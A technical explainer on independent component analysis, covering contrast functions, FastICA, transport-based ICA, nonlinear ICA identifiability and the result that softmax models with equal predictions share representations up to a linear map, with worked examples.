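### Components that are nearly Gaussian

Under Comon's theorem, even the slightest departure from Gaussianity is enough to fix the axes if one knows the distribution of x exactly, but in a finite sample a slight departure gives only a weak signal of where the axes lie.

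Forré's treatment includes a quantity, ζ_j, that measures this signal. Let η_j be the slope of the log density of s_j. Then ζ_j is the average of η_j² times the variance of s_j. For smooth, positive densities that fall off fast enough, Forré proves that ζ_j is at least 1 and equals 1 only for a Gaussian.

Suppose an analyst has a white mixture of two components, knows both of their densities, and wants to estimate the angle of rotation. The derivative of the log density with respect to the angle is η₁(s₁)s₂ − η₂(s₂)s₁. Each product η_j(s_j)s_j averages to −1, so the average square of this derivative is

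ζ₁ + ζ₂ − 2.

By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of estimates, any unbiased estimate of the angle from N independent inputs has a standard error of at least 1/√(N(ζ₁ + ζ₂ − 2)) radians. If both components are Gaussian, the denominator is 0 and the angle cannot be estimated. If only one is Gaussian, the denominator is positive, which agrees with Comon's theorem.

The Student distribution illustrates how quickly the required sample size grows as the components become closer to Gaussian. It is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the difference shrinks as its parameter ν increases. Its ζ is 1 + 6/((ν − 2)(ν + 3)). If both components have this distribution, the bound gives the following minimum sample sizes for a standard error of one degree.

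| ν | ζ | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 6,600 |
| 10 | 1.058 | 28,000 |
| 30 | 1.0065 | 253,000 |
| 100 | 1.0006 | 2.8 million |

Comon's theorem guarantees the same axes in all four rows, but with 10,000 inputs each, two analysts could expect to agree closely only in the first row. In practice they would need more data than the table shows, because they wouldn't know the densities.

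How a method measures departure from a Gaussian also matters. Forré gives the example of a variable that, scaled to variance 1, is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. It is clearly not Gaussian, but its first five moments are the same as those of a standard Gaussian. Two independent components with this distribution have a unique pair of independent axes up to order and sign, but a method that uses only fourth moments would score every rotation the same.

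## Contrast functions and the FastICA algorithm

Comon's theorem guarantees that the independent axes are unique up to order and signs, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. ICA methods therefore give every rotation a score and search for the rotation that scores highest.

### What the score must satisfy

A contrast function is a score that reaches its maximum only at the independent axes. Comon (2004) sets out three requirements in *Contrasts, Independent Component Analysis, and Blind Deconvolution*. For whitened data z and an orthogonal matrix V, let Ψ(Vz) be the score of the coordinates Vz.

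- Invariance: reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves Ψ unchanged.
- Domination: if the coordinates are already independent, no orthogonal matrix can raise Ψ.
- Discrimination: if the coordinates are already independent, only a signed permutation keeps Ψ at its maximum.

If V makes the coordinates of z independent, the maximizers of Ψ are V and the matrices that differ from V by a signed permutation.

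### Mutual information and negentropy

The most direct contrast measures dependence itself. The mutual information of the coordinates y₁, …, y_D is

I(y) = H(y₁) + … + H(y_D) − H(y),

where H is the entropy, the average of minus the log density. Mutual information is 0 if the coordinates are independent and positive otherwise, so −I is a contrast. So (2022), in *Independent component analysis*, proves the discrimination property in two lines. A rotation that keeps I at 0 also keeps the coordinates independent, and by Comon's theorem only signed permutations do that.

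Rotating the data doesn't change the joint entropy H(y), because a rotation preserves volume. Only the entropies of the single coordinates vary. Among all distributions with variance 1, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, so we can measure how far a coordinate is from Gaussian by its shortfall,

J(y_i) = H(Gaussian) − H(y_i).

This is the negentropy, and it is 0 only for a Gaussian. Substituting it gives

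I(y) = C − (J(y₁) + … + J(y_D)),

where C is the same for every rotation. The most independent coordinates are thus the ones with the largest total negentropy. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, connect this with the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so mixing the components lowers the total and unmixing them raises it.

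Negentropy is hard to use because it depends on the whole density of each coordinate, which an analyst would have to estimate again for every rotation. Most ICA algorithms replace it with an average that is easier to compute.

### Kurtosis and a worked example

The oldest substitute is the excess kurtosis. For a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

which is 0 for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions such as the uniform, and positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then kurt(as₁ + bs₂) = a⁴kurt(s₁) + b⁴kurt(s₂).

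Return to the white square, and suppose that its position and size are independent and each spread evenly between −√3 and √3. Both have variance 1, and E[s⁴] = 9/5, so both have excess kurtosis −1.2. After a rotation by θ, each coordinate has kurtosis −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), and the two absolute values add up to

2.4(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) = 1.8 + 0.6 cos 4θ.

Uniform variables also have simple entropies, so we can compute the exact negentropy and mutual information for comparison, using natural logarithms.

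| Rotation from the true axes | Summed absolute kurtosis | Summed negentropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.4 | 0.353 | 0 |
| 18.4° (left by whitening) | 1.968 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 45° | 1.2 | 0.046 | 0.307 |

All three columns rank the rotations the same way. The cosine of 4θ repeats every 90 degrees, so the summed kurtosis has its maximum at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate after each of these rotations gives four more orthogonal matrices, and together the eight matrices are all the signed permutations in two dimensions.

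The same argument works for D components with kurtoses k₁, …, k_D. After an orthogonal map U with entries u_ij, coordinate i has kurtosis u_i1⁴k₁ + … + u_iD⁴k_D. The squared entries in each column of U sum to 1, so their fourth powers sum to less than 1 unless the column has only one nonzero entry. Mixing therefore lowers the summed absolute kurtosis, as long as no more than one component has kurtosis 0. This condition is stricter than the one in Comon's theorem, which excludes only Gaussians.

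### Log cosh

Kurtosis belongs to a larger family. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, compares the average of almost any even function G that isn't quadratic with its average for a standard Gaussian ν:

E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)].

Taking G(y) = y⁴ gives the kurtosis. A quadratic G would be useless because whitening has already set every variance to 1. Hyvärinen and Oja square this difference to approximate the negentropy. One of the two functions they recommend is G(y) = log cosh y, which behaves like y²/2 near 0 and like |y| far from 0. In the example, log cosh averages 0.401 for position or size alone and 0.385 for the mixture at 45 degrees. A Gaussian gives 0.375, so the mixture is again more Gaussian than position or size alone.

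Log cosh has weaker theoretical support than mutual information. Hyvärinen proved that such a score has a local optimum at each independent component, under a condition on the component's distribution. For most distributions, the claim that the highest score always lies at a component was a conjecture based on simulations.

### The FastICA algorithm

Early ICA algorithms increased the contrast in many small steps, and the user had to choose the step size. In 1996 Hyvärinen and Oja introduced a faster method, now called FastICA, in *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis*. Hyvärinen then extended it from kurtosis to general G. Let g be the derivative of G and g′ the derivative of g. For log cosh, g(u) = tanh u and g′(u) = 1 − tanh² u.

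To find a single axis, the algorithm starts from a random vector w of length 1 and repeats two operations on the whitened data z:

1. Update: w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where E is the average over the inputs.
2. Normalize: w = w⁺/‖w⁺‖, so that the coordinate wᵀz has variance 1 again.

It stops when the old and new w lie on the same line. They may point in opposite directions, since the sign is arbitrary.

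The update comes from Newton's method. At an optimum of E[G(wᵀz)] among vectors of length 1, the gradient E[z g(wᵀz)] must be a multiple of w, say βw. Newton's method solves this equation by dividing the error by its derivative, which is the matrix E[zzᵀg′(wᵀz)] − βI. Inverting a matrix at every step is slow, so FastICA replaces E[zzᵀg′(wᵀz)] with E[zzᵀ]E[g′(wᵀz)]. For white data that is just a number times the identity. The step becomes

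w⁺ = w − (E[z g(wᵀz)] − βw)/(E[g′(wᵀz)] − β),

and multiplying by β − E[g′(wᵀz)], which affects only the length and sign of w⁺, gives the update above. The unknown β cancels.

The example shows how fast this can be. Use kurtosis, so that g(u) = u³ up to a constant factor, and write w = (c, d) in terms of the true axes. The coordinate is cs₁ + ds₂, and working out the averages gives

w⁺ = −1.2 (c³, d³).

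Each step cubes the ratio d/c. The whitening example starts with a ratio of 1/3, which is 18.4 degrees from a true axis. One step reduces the ratio to 1/27, or 2.1 degrees, and a second reduces it to 1/19,683, or 0.003 degrees. Only a start at exactly 45 degrees makes no progress. Even a start at 44 degrees is within 0.02 degrees of a true axis after five steps.

To find all D axes, FastICA stores them as the rows of a matrix W. Updating each row separately could send several rows to the same component, so the algorithm makes them perpendicular after every round:

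1. Start from a random orthogonal matrix W.
2. Apply the update to every row.
3. Replace W by (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows stop turning.

Step 3, symmetric orthogonalization, uses the same inverse square root as symmetric whitening. It treats all the rows alike and gives each one length 1, so they need no separate normalization. The alternative, deflation, finds one axis at a time and subtracts from each new w its projections on the axes already found. Deflation is convenient for finding only a few components.

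### What can go wrong

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it uses fourth powers. Suppose that one of 1,000 values of the square's position is wrongly recorded as 10. The average fourth power rises from 1.8 to 11.8, and the kurtosis goes from −1.2 to nearly 7, even after rescaling to variance 1. The average of log cosh rises only from 0.401 to 0.410. Hyvärinen tested this with four mixed signals and four outliers of ±10. The estimates based on kurtosis were clearly worse than those based on tanh or on g(u) = u exp(−u²/2). The gap widened when he computed the covariance matrix without the outliers, which implies that a few extreme inputs can also spoil the whitening.

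A finite sample can mislead ICA even when the data contain no errors. The estimated kurtosis of N Gaussian values has a standard error of about √(24/N), or 0.15 for 1,000 inputs, so a component with a kurtosis of 0.1 is practically indistinguishable from a Gaussian. The search makes this worse by picking the most extreme of many directions. With 769 inputs and 768 coordinates, which is just enough to whiten, every input has a direction along which all the other inputs have the same value. The kurtosis along that direction is about 764, far above that of any plausible component, but the direction describes one picture instead of a property of the data. Hyvärinen and Oja call this overlearning and recommend discarding low-variance directions before ICA, although that can create a mismatch between two encoders.

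A contrast can also miss a component that is far from Gaussian. If w already points along a component s, the FastICA update returns w multiplied by

E[s g(s)] − E[g′(s)].

When this number is 0, the update gives no direction, and Hyvärinen's guarantee does not cover the component. For g(u) = u³ the number is the kurtosis, which is 0 for Forré's three-valued variable because its first five moments match a Gaussian's. With tanh the number is −0.164, so log cosh can find that component, though it cannot find some others.

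Jha, Besserve and Buchholz (2026), in *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport*, computed the log cosh contrast on 10,000 Poisson counts with a mean of 3 and compared it with its spread over Gaussian samples of the same size. It was only 3.8 standard deviations from the Gaussian average, compared with 1,323 for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution. In mixtures of two discrete components, the direction that maximized the log cosh contrast was up to 44 degrees from a true axis, close to the largest possible error of 45 degrees.

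Finally, the search can stop at a local maximum, a rotation that scores higher than nearby rotations but is not the best. The two uniform components have no such maxima, and Hyvärinen reports a proof that the kurtosis version reaches a true component from almost any starting point. For general G, the proof covers only starting points near a solution. Comon called it an open question whether such maxima exist when the data also contain non-Gaussian noise or more components than coordinates, and a trained representation could easily have both.

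False peaks could lead two analysts to obtain different axes from identical representations. Before comparing two encoders, it therefore makes sense to run ICA several times on the same representation from different starts, because any disagreement among those runs comes from the search.

### Learned and transport-based contrasts in 2026

Two lines of work in 2026 try to remove the need to choose G. The first keeps FastICA and learns g from the data. The best g for a component is minus the slope of its log density, called the score function. Under regularity conditions it attains the Cramér–Rao bound, and any other g is less accurate. In *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function*, Watts and Manton (2026) project the whitened data on 12 random directions and estimate the characteristic function of each projection at five low frequencies. They convert these estimates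 into slopes, average them, and store the result in a table that FastICA uses in place of tanh.

They tested it with eight components, 1,000 inputs and 100 trials for each type of component. On smooth components slightly more peaked than a Gaussian, the learned g was about as accurate as tanh. On Poisson counts with a mean of 0.5, tanh did worse, while the learned g stayed close to the best fixed choice, a function suited to skewed data. The running time was similar to ordinary FastICA's. In each test all eight components had the same distribution, which suits a method that learns a single g. It's unclear how well the method would work on hundreds of coordinates, because random projections of many components are nearly Gaussian. The slope of a Gaussian's log density is linear, and the FastICA update returns 0 when g is linear.

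The second line of work replaces the contrast function with the squared Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average squared distance that values must move to turn their distribution into a Gaussian. Jha and colleagues use this distance, and Laplante, Ambroise and Humbert (2026) use it independently in *Contrast-Free ICA and Causal Inference via Wasserstein Distances to the Gaussian*. In one dimension it's easy to compute by sorting the N projected values, pairing them in order with the values expected from a sorted Gaussian sample, and averaging the squared gaps. The distance is 0.046 for the square's position and 0.007 for the mixture at 45 degrees.

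Both papers show that the sum of these distances over all coordinates is a contrast whenever at most one component is Gaussian and the variances are finite. Suppose each component s_j is paired with a standard Gaussian variable, independently for each j, so that their mean squared difference is as small as possible, and call this minimum d_j. If the squares of the weights α_j add up to 1, the mixture of these Gaussians with those weights is also a standard Gaussian. Its mean squared difference from the same mixture of the components is α₁²d₁ + … + α_D²d_D, so the mixture's distance is at most that sum. Equality requires this pairing of the two mixtures to preserve order, which fails when two or more weights are nonzero, unless all the components being mixed are Gaussian. Each column of an orthogonal matrix also has squares that sum to 1, so adding the bounds over its rows gives a total of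 at most d₁ + … + d_D, which only signed permutations reach.

Every non-Gaussian component has a nonzero distance, so this contrast has no equivalent of the zero-kurtosis problem. For the Poisson counts with a mean of 3, the contrast was 649 standard deviations from the Gaussian average. For the mixtures of two discrete components, its maximum was always within 0.12 degrees of a true axis.

Jha and colleagues then compared their algorithm, OT-ICA, with FastICA on mixtures of continuous and discrete components, using 10,000 inputs and ten trials per setting. They measured the Amari error, which is 0 when the estimated axes match the true ones up to order and scale. They called an error below 0.1 near-perfect, below 0.3 good, and 0.5 or more a failure.

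| Components | FastICA | OT-ICA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.255 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.451 | 0.261 |
| 30 | 0.671 | 0.335 |

On purely continuous mixtures, OT-ICA's error was 40–45% lower than FastICA's. But with four easy components the two methods' errors were close, at 0.016 and 0.019, and both removed eye blinks from a recording of brain activity about equally well. OT-ICA also takes more computation, because it sorts the data at every step and tries many starting directions.

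Laplante and colleagues prove that the contrast measured from N samples approaches the true one for all rotations at once, at a rate of about N^(−1/4), if slightly more than four moments are finite. Halving that bound takes about 16 times as much data. Jha and colleagues study the peak near one true axis and find that for smooth densities the error in the peak's direction shrinks like N^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. If a component takes some value with positive probability, as counts do, the peak has a sharp corner and, with enough data, lies exactly at the true axis.

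Neither result ensures that an algorithm reaches the right peak. With ten or more components, all discrete, every method Jha and colleagues tried had an error above 0.5. The Wasserstein contrast was still much higher at the true axes than in random directions, but few searches reached those axes. In one type of mixture, the share of random starts that led to a true axis fell from 44% with two components to 2% with ten. At 2%, the 40 starts that OT-ICA makes for each axis in ten dimensions would have only about a 55% chance of finding a true axis.

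## Nonlinear mixtures, and the first methods that ended with a linear ICA step (1999 to 2021)

Comon's theorem covers linear mixtures, but few kinds of data are linear mixtures of anything simple. In the pictures of the white square, for example, a pixel stays black until the edge of the square reaches it and then turns white, so its brightness is not a weighted sum of position and size. The obvious extension replaces the mixing matrix with a function,

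x = g(s),

where g is smooth and invertible and the components s₁, …, s_D are independent. An encoder that inverted g would return the components. One might hope to find it by training a flexible network until its outputs are independent, but far too many networks pass that test.

### Independent coordinates that mix everything

Darmois showed this in 1952, a year before his paper on linear factor analysis. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, his construction starts from any two variables x₁ and x₂ and replaces x₂ with its rank among all cases that have the same x₁,

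z = P(second variable < x₂ | first variable = x₁).

The rank z is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so z is independent of x₁. No information is lost, because x₁ and z together determine x₂. With more variables, one ranks each new variable among the cases that agree on all the earlier ones. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) extended this construction to whole families of solutions and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing. The full article followed in 1999.

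The first variable can be anything, including a mixture. Suppose the square's position p and size s are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We take their sum, t = p + s, as the first variable. Among pictures with the same sum t ≤ 1, the position is spread evenly between 0 and t, so its rank is p/t. For t > 1, its rank is (1 − s)/(2 − t). We then replace t with its rank among all pictures, which is t²/2 for t ≤ 1 and 1 − (2 − t)²/2 for t > 1.

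The two new coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, like p and s. But moving the square from p = 0.2 to p = 0.6 while keeping its size at s = 0.6 changes the new coordinates from (0.32, 0.25) to (0.68, 0.5), so both change although only the position did. The new representation has the same distribution as (p, s), so no test of independence, or of how far each coordinate is from Gaussian, can distinguish the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the components.

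### The impossibility theorem of 2019

In the 2010s many researchers nevertheless tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabeled images, so that changing one true factor would change only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this is impossible without further assumptions. If there are at least two factors, and they are independent and have a joint density, then infinitely many invertible functions map them to new variables that have the same distribution, but in which every new variable depends on every old factor almost everywhere.

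The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its rank, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Apply an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, coordinate by coordinate.

Independent standard Gaussians stay independent after the rotation in step 3, so step 4 returns variables with the original distribution. For the white square, a rotation by 45 degrees sends p = 0.8 and s = 0.5 to (0.72, 0.72), and p = 0.2 and s = 0.5 to (0.28, 0.28). Linear ICA has this rotation problem only with Gaussian factors, because it cannot transform a single coordinate nonlinearly. Nonlinear mixing allows any continuous factor to be transformed into a Gaussian, so the problem extends to all continuous factors.

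Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of some data. The same data could have come from the new variables, and relative to those the representation is entangled. The method has access only to the data, so it can't be right in both cases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. They don't rule out disentanglement in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can use.

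Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models: six methods at six settings each, with 50 random starts, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. All six methods were variational autoencoders, which push a noisy version of the representation towards a simple distribution, with an extra term meant to encourage disentanglement. The random start and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true factors. Disentanglement scores shouldn't depend on the order or signs of the coordinates, so their variation between random starts suggests that separate runs did not agree up to a signed permutation. Part of the trouble was that most methods did not even produce uncorrelated coordinates. The noisy samples were nearly uncorrelated, but the averages that people use as the representation generally became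 more correlated as the extra term grew stronger.

### What a second distribution adds

The constructions above assume that all data points are independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution changes over time, a single false solution has to make the components independent in every period.

Changing variances can identify even Gaussian components. Linear ICA cannot separate two independent Gaussian components that both have variance 1. But if the variance of the first rises to 4 in a later period, coordinates rotated by 45 degrees have a covariance of size (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in that period, which rules out the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the same intuition for nonlinear mixtures, where the number of independence conditions is multiplied by the number of periods. It also helps if each component depends on its own past, because two components then have to be independent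 at every time lag.

A different remedy restricts the mixing function g instead of adding information, but the restriction can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if g is locally a rotation at every point, then g is a single rotation and a shift, so no nonlinear mixing is left.

### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned the idea of changing distributions into a method that uses ordinary network training:

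1. Cut a time series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label each data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a network to predict the label from the data point alone. Its output layer computes a linear score for each segment from the last hidden layer h(x) and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. Discard the output layer and apply linear ICA to h(x).

The theory assumes that within segment τ, component i has log density

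λ_i(τ) q(s_i) + constant,

where the function q stays the same and only the number λ_i(τ) changes. With q(s) = −s²/2 this is a Gaussian whose variance, 1/λ_i(τ), changes between segments. With q(s) = −|s| it is a Laplace distribution whose width changes.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier learns the true probabilities. For segments of equal length, its scores then satisfy

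w_τᵀh(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x),

where w_τ and b_τ are the output weights for segment τ, p_τ is the density of the data there, and the weights for segment 1 are fixed at zero. The density of x is the density of the components multiplied by a factor for how much g stretches or squeezes volume at that point. Since g is the same in every segment, this factor cancels in the difference, which leaves

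w_τᵀh(x) + b_τ = Σ_i (λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)) q(s_i) + c_τ,

where c_τ doesn't depend on x. This is the crucial step, because the unknown nonlinear function has disappeared. The left side is linear in h(x) and the right side is linear in the values q(s_i). There is one such equation per segment, and if the differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1) form a matrix of rank D, we can solve the equations:

q(s) = Ah(x) + d.

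The matrix A is invertible if h has D coordinates, because each q(s_i) depends on its own component and none is a linear combination of the others.

For example, suppose that in a film of the white square, position p and size s are Gaussian with mean 0 and variances (1, 1) in the first segment, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. The log density of the second segment minus that of the first is 0.375p² − 0.69, so the classifier needs p² to tell these two segments apart. It needs s² to tell the third from the first. If the last hidden layer has two coordinates, they must be two different mixtures of p² and s², apart from constants. If the two variances always rose and fell together, the classifier would need only p² + s², and the rank condition would fail.

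### What the linear ICA step recovers

Linear ICA can separate p² from s² only if they are independent in the pooled data, and independence within each segment does not guarantee this. In the film above, p² and s² each average 2 over the three segments, but their product averages 3 instead of 4, so they are correlated. Adding a fourth segment with variances (4, 4) makes them independent, because every combination of variances then occurs equally often. Hyvärinen and Morioka take independence in the pooled data as given in 2016, while the later review by Hyvärinen and colleagues lists it as a separate assumption. According to the review, a 2020 proof by Khemakhem and colleagues avoids this assumption.

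The other requirement of Comon's theorem holds automatically. The density can integrate to 1 only if the function q has an upper limit, and a variable with an upper limit isn't Gaussian.

The method recovers q(s_i), which is usually not s_i itself. For a Gaussian component with changing variance, q(s_i) is s_i², so a square displaced to the left gets the same value as one displaced equally far to the right. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can still be recovered in principle if q depends only on |s| and always rises or always falls with it. The inputs where s_i = 0 then form a surface that divides the input space in two, and one can assign a plus sign to one side and a minus sign to the other. This yields each component up to a function that preserves or reverses order, though they warn that the procedure may be very hard to carry out.

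Two networks trained separately in this way must also agree up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because each hidden layer is such a transformation of the same vector q(s). ICA reduces the difference to a signed permutation. This result assumes a model of how the data were generated, whereas Roeder and colleagues later compared such classifiers directly.

Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial components mixed by a neural network. After FastICA, the outputs correlated reasonably well with the true q(s_i), while the other methods they tried failed on nonlinear mixtures. Results improved with more segments and worsened with more mixing layers. They also trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers, then used the learned features to predict whether a volunteer was seeing, hearing or feeling a stimulus, or none of these. The features gave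 better predictions than all the alternatives. This is evidence that the features are useful, but not that the particular axes found by ICA matter, since Hyvärinen and Morioka note that whitening alone would have given the same accuracy.

### Other auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the labels can come from any observed variable, not just time, if the components are independent given its value and their distributions change enough with it. The variable could be the patient in a medical study or the country in an international one. A continuous variable has no classes to predict, so *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* instead trains a classifier to tell real pairs of a data point and its auxiliary value from pairs in which the auxiliary value was drawn at random. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) also describes this task.

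The general theorem, like the one for time segments, describes a perfectly trained classifier. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates it under the name "infinite-sample identifiability".

### Contrastive learning with pairs of images

For a still image, the auxiliary information can be a second image. Contrastive learning, a common way to train image encoders, pairs each image with a "positive", which is a variation of it, and compares it with many "negatives", which are images drawn at random. The InfoNCE loss falls as the encoder makes the image's vector more similar to the positive's vector than to the negatives' vectors. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an encoder trained this way recovers the true factors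 up to an orthogonal map.

They assume that the factors form a vector u of length 1, spread uniformly over a sphere, and that the encoder also returns vectors of length 1. Given u, the partner's factors u⁺ have a density proportional to

exp(κ uᵀu⁺).

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the sphere centered at u, and κ sets how narrow it is.

Write h(u) for the encoder's output on the image with factors u, and suppose the loss scores a pair by κh(u)ᵀh(u⁺). With unlimited negatives, the best possible score is the logarithm of how much more often two images occur as partners than by chance, plus a term that depends only on the first image. The factors are uniform, so chance treats all partners alike, and a perfect encoder satisfies

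κh(u)ᵀh(u⁺) = κuᵀu⁺ + c(u).

Setting u⁺ = u makes both inner products 1, so c(u) = 0 and h preserves every inner product. It therefore sends the perpendicular axes of the factor space to perpendicular unit vectors, and the coordinates of h(u) along those vectors are the coordinates of u. So h is an orthogonal map, and two encoders trained this way differ only by an orthogonal map. ICA cannot remove that rotation, because rotating a uniform distribution on a sphere leaves it unchanged.

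The most important assumption is isotropy, meaning that κ is the same in all directions. Partners must typically differ from the original as much in one factor as in any other. If they typically differed five times as much in size as in position, the encoder could match them only by stretching position five times as much as size, which it can't do while keeping all its vectors on the sphere.

Practitioners usually make partners by cropping an image and changing its colors. This alters the colors a lot but hardly changes the kind of object, so isotropy looks doubtful. Nobody can check it directly for natural images, because it concerns their true factors, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge are inaccessible. Even a good fit to the loss would show only that the pairs are isotropic in some set of coordinates, which may not be the ones that generated the images.

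Zimmermann and colleagues report that their findings hold in experiments even when the data severely violate the assumptions. But when they made the partners by augmentation, with crops and color changes, instead of drawing them from an assumed distribution, the share of the factors' variance that the encoder recovered fell to 45.5%. (Nelson and colleagues later replaced assumptions about pairs with the assumption that part of the network nearly preserves distances.)

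With another distribution of pairs, the rotation ambiguity also disappears. Suppose the log density of a partner falls with the sum of the absolute changes, |Δp| + |Δs|, and the loss uses the same sum to compare vectors. A change of (1, 1) then has size 2, but after a rotation by 45 degrees it becomes (0, √2), which has size 1.41. Only signed permutations preserve all such sizes, and Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the encoder recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale. As with isotropy, however, one has to know how the factors differ within a pair before choosing the loss.

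### Several views and whitening

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, also learns from pairs of views, such as images of the same scene from two cameras. In its nonlinear form, each view has its own encoder. Training whitens both outputs and maximizes the sum of the singular values of the covariance matrix between them, which measures their total correlation. Without whitening, an encoder could raise the covariance just by enlarging its output, or by repeating the best-correlated feature in every coordinate. Rotating either output leaves the singular values unchanged, so this objective leaves at least a rotation of each output undetermined.

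Han, Matthes and Shen (2025), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors*, give conditions under which nonlinear CCA recovers the factors up to an affine map. The factors behind the two views must be jointly Gaussian, and ρ_D must exceed ρ₁², where ρ₁ and ρ_D are the largest and smallest correlations between matching factors. The second condition is needed because a nonlinear function of one factor can be more correlated between the views than another factor is, and can replace it in the representation. If position has correlation 0.9 between the views, its square has correlation 0.81. If size has correlation only 0.7, an encoder with two coordinates does better to return position and its square, and size is lost. If size had correlation 0.85, the encoder would return position and size.

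*Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) extends the same team's result to three or more views. Each view is now an unknown nonlinear function of a linear mixture of shared factors plus its own noise. Under a similar condition on the correlations, each pair of views determines the subspace they share, up to a separate orthogonal map for each view. Averaging the projections onto these subspaces then isolates what all views share, because only directions that belong to every pair keep their full length. This removes factors shared by only some of the views, such as an object that only two of three cameras can see.

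Han and colleagues tested this on three artificial views with five dimensions each. The angles between the learned and true subspaces averaged about 5 degrees, and the largest was about 8 degrees. On rendered images with 11 known factors, the average was about 8 degrees and the largest about 10.5. InfoNCE did almost as well in both tests. When the smallest correlation was below the square of the largest, the largest angle stayed large, as the theory predicts. The guarantee for finite samples assumes the encoders are already trained, so it doesn't cover errors made in training.

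The factors are Gaussian in the main version of both theorems, so linear ICA could not determine the remaining rotation. The proofs also extend to some other distributions, including the Gamma and the Poisson. For those, an ICA step could in principle determine the axes if the recovered factors are independent of one another.

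## Classifiers and language models with equal predictions agree up to a linear map (2020)

In time-contrastive learning, two encoders agree because each recovers the same factors, so the result depends on assumptions about how the data arose. Roeder and colleagues compare the two encoders directly, without such assumptions. They prove that if two networks of a common type give the same probabilities for every input, and their output layers meet a condition called diversity, then their representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

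### The model family

The networks predict a target y, such as a class or the next word, from an input x. The encoder f gives a vector f(x) with D coordinates, and a second function g gives each possible target a vector g(y) of the same length. The score of a target is the inner product of the two vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

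where the sum runs over all candidate targets y′. Many networks have this form.

| Model | Input x | f(x) | g(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | An image | Last hidden layer | Output weights of class y |
| GPT-2 and similar language models | The text so far | Last hidden layer at the latest token | Output weights of token y |
| BERT, which fills in missing words | Text with some tokens hidden | Last hidden layer at a hidden token | Vector for token y |
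| Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC) | Part of an image | Output of one network | Output of another network for a candidate part y |

A token is a word or a piece of one. In every row, f(x) is the last representation before the scores. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) still considers only the last layer because existing identifiability results apply there.

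### The freedom that always remains

Choose any invertible matrix A, and replace f with Af and g with A^(−T)g, where A^(−T) is the inverse of Aᵀ. Then

(Af(x))ᵀ(A^(−T)g(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA^(−T)g(y) = f(x)ᵀg(y).

Every score and every probability stays the same. Cain made this change by hand to a network for handwritten digits.

The second freedom concerns only g. Adding the same vector v to every g(y) changes all the scores for an input by the same amount, f(x)ᵀv, which the softmax cancels.

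### The proof

Suppose that (f, g) and (f′, g′) give the same probabilities, and let a and b be two targets.

1. Compare likelihood ratios. The ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x) is the same in both models. Within each model, the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:
exp(f(x)ᵀg(a))/exp(f(x)ᵀg(b)) = exp(f′(x)ᵀg′(a))/exp(f′(x)ᵀg′(b)).
2. Take logarithms:
(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x).
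3. Repeat this for D pairs of targets. Let the D difference vectors g(a) − g(b) be the columns of a matrix L, and let the corresponding vectors from the second model be the columns of L′. The D equations become
Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. Solve for f(x). If L and L′ are invertible, then
f(x) = Af′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

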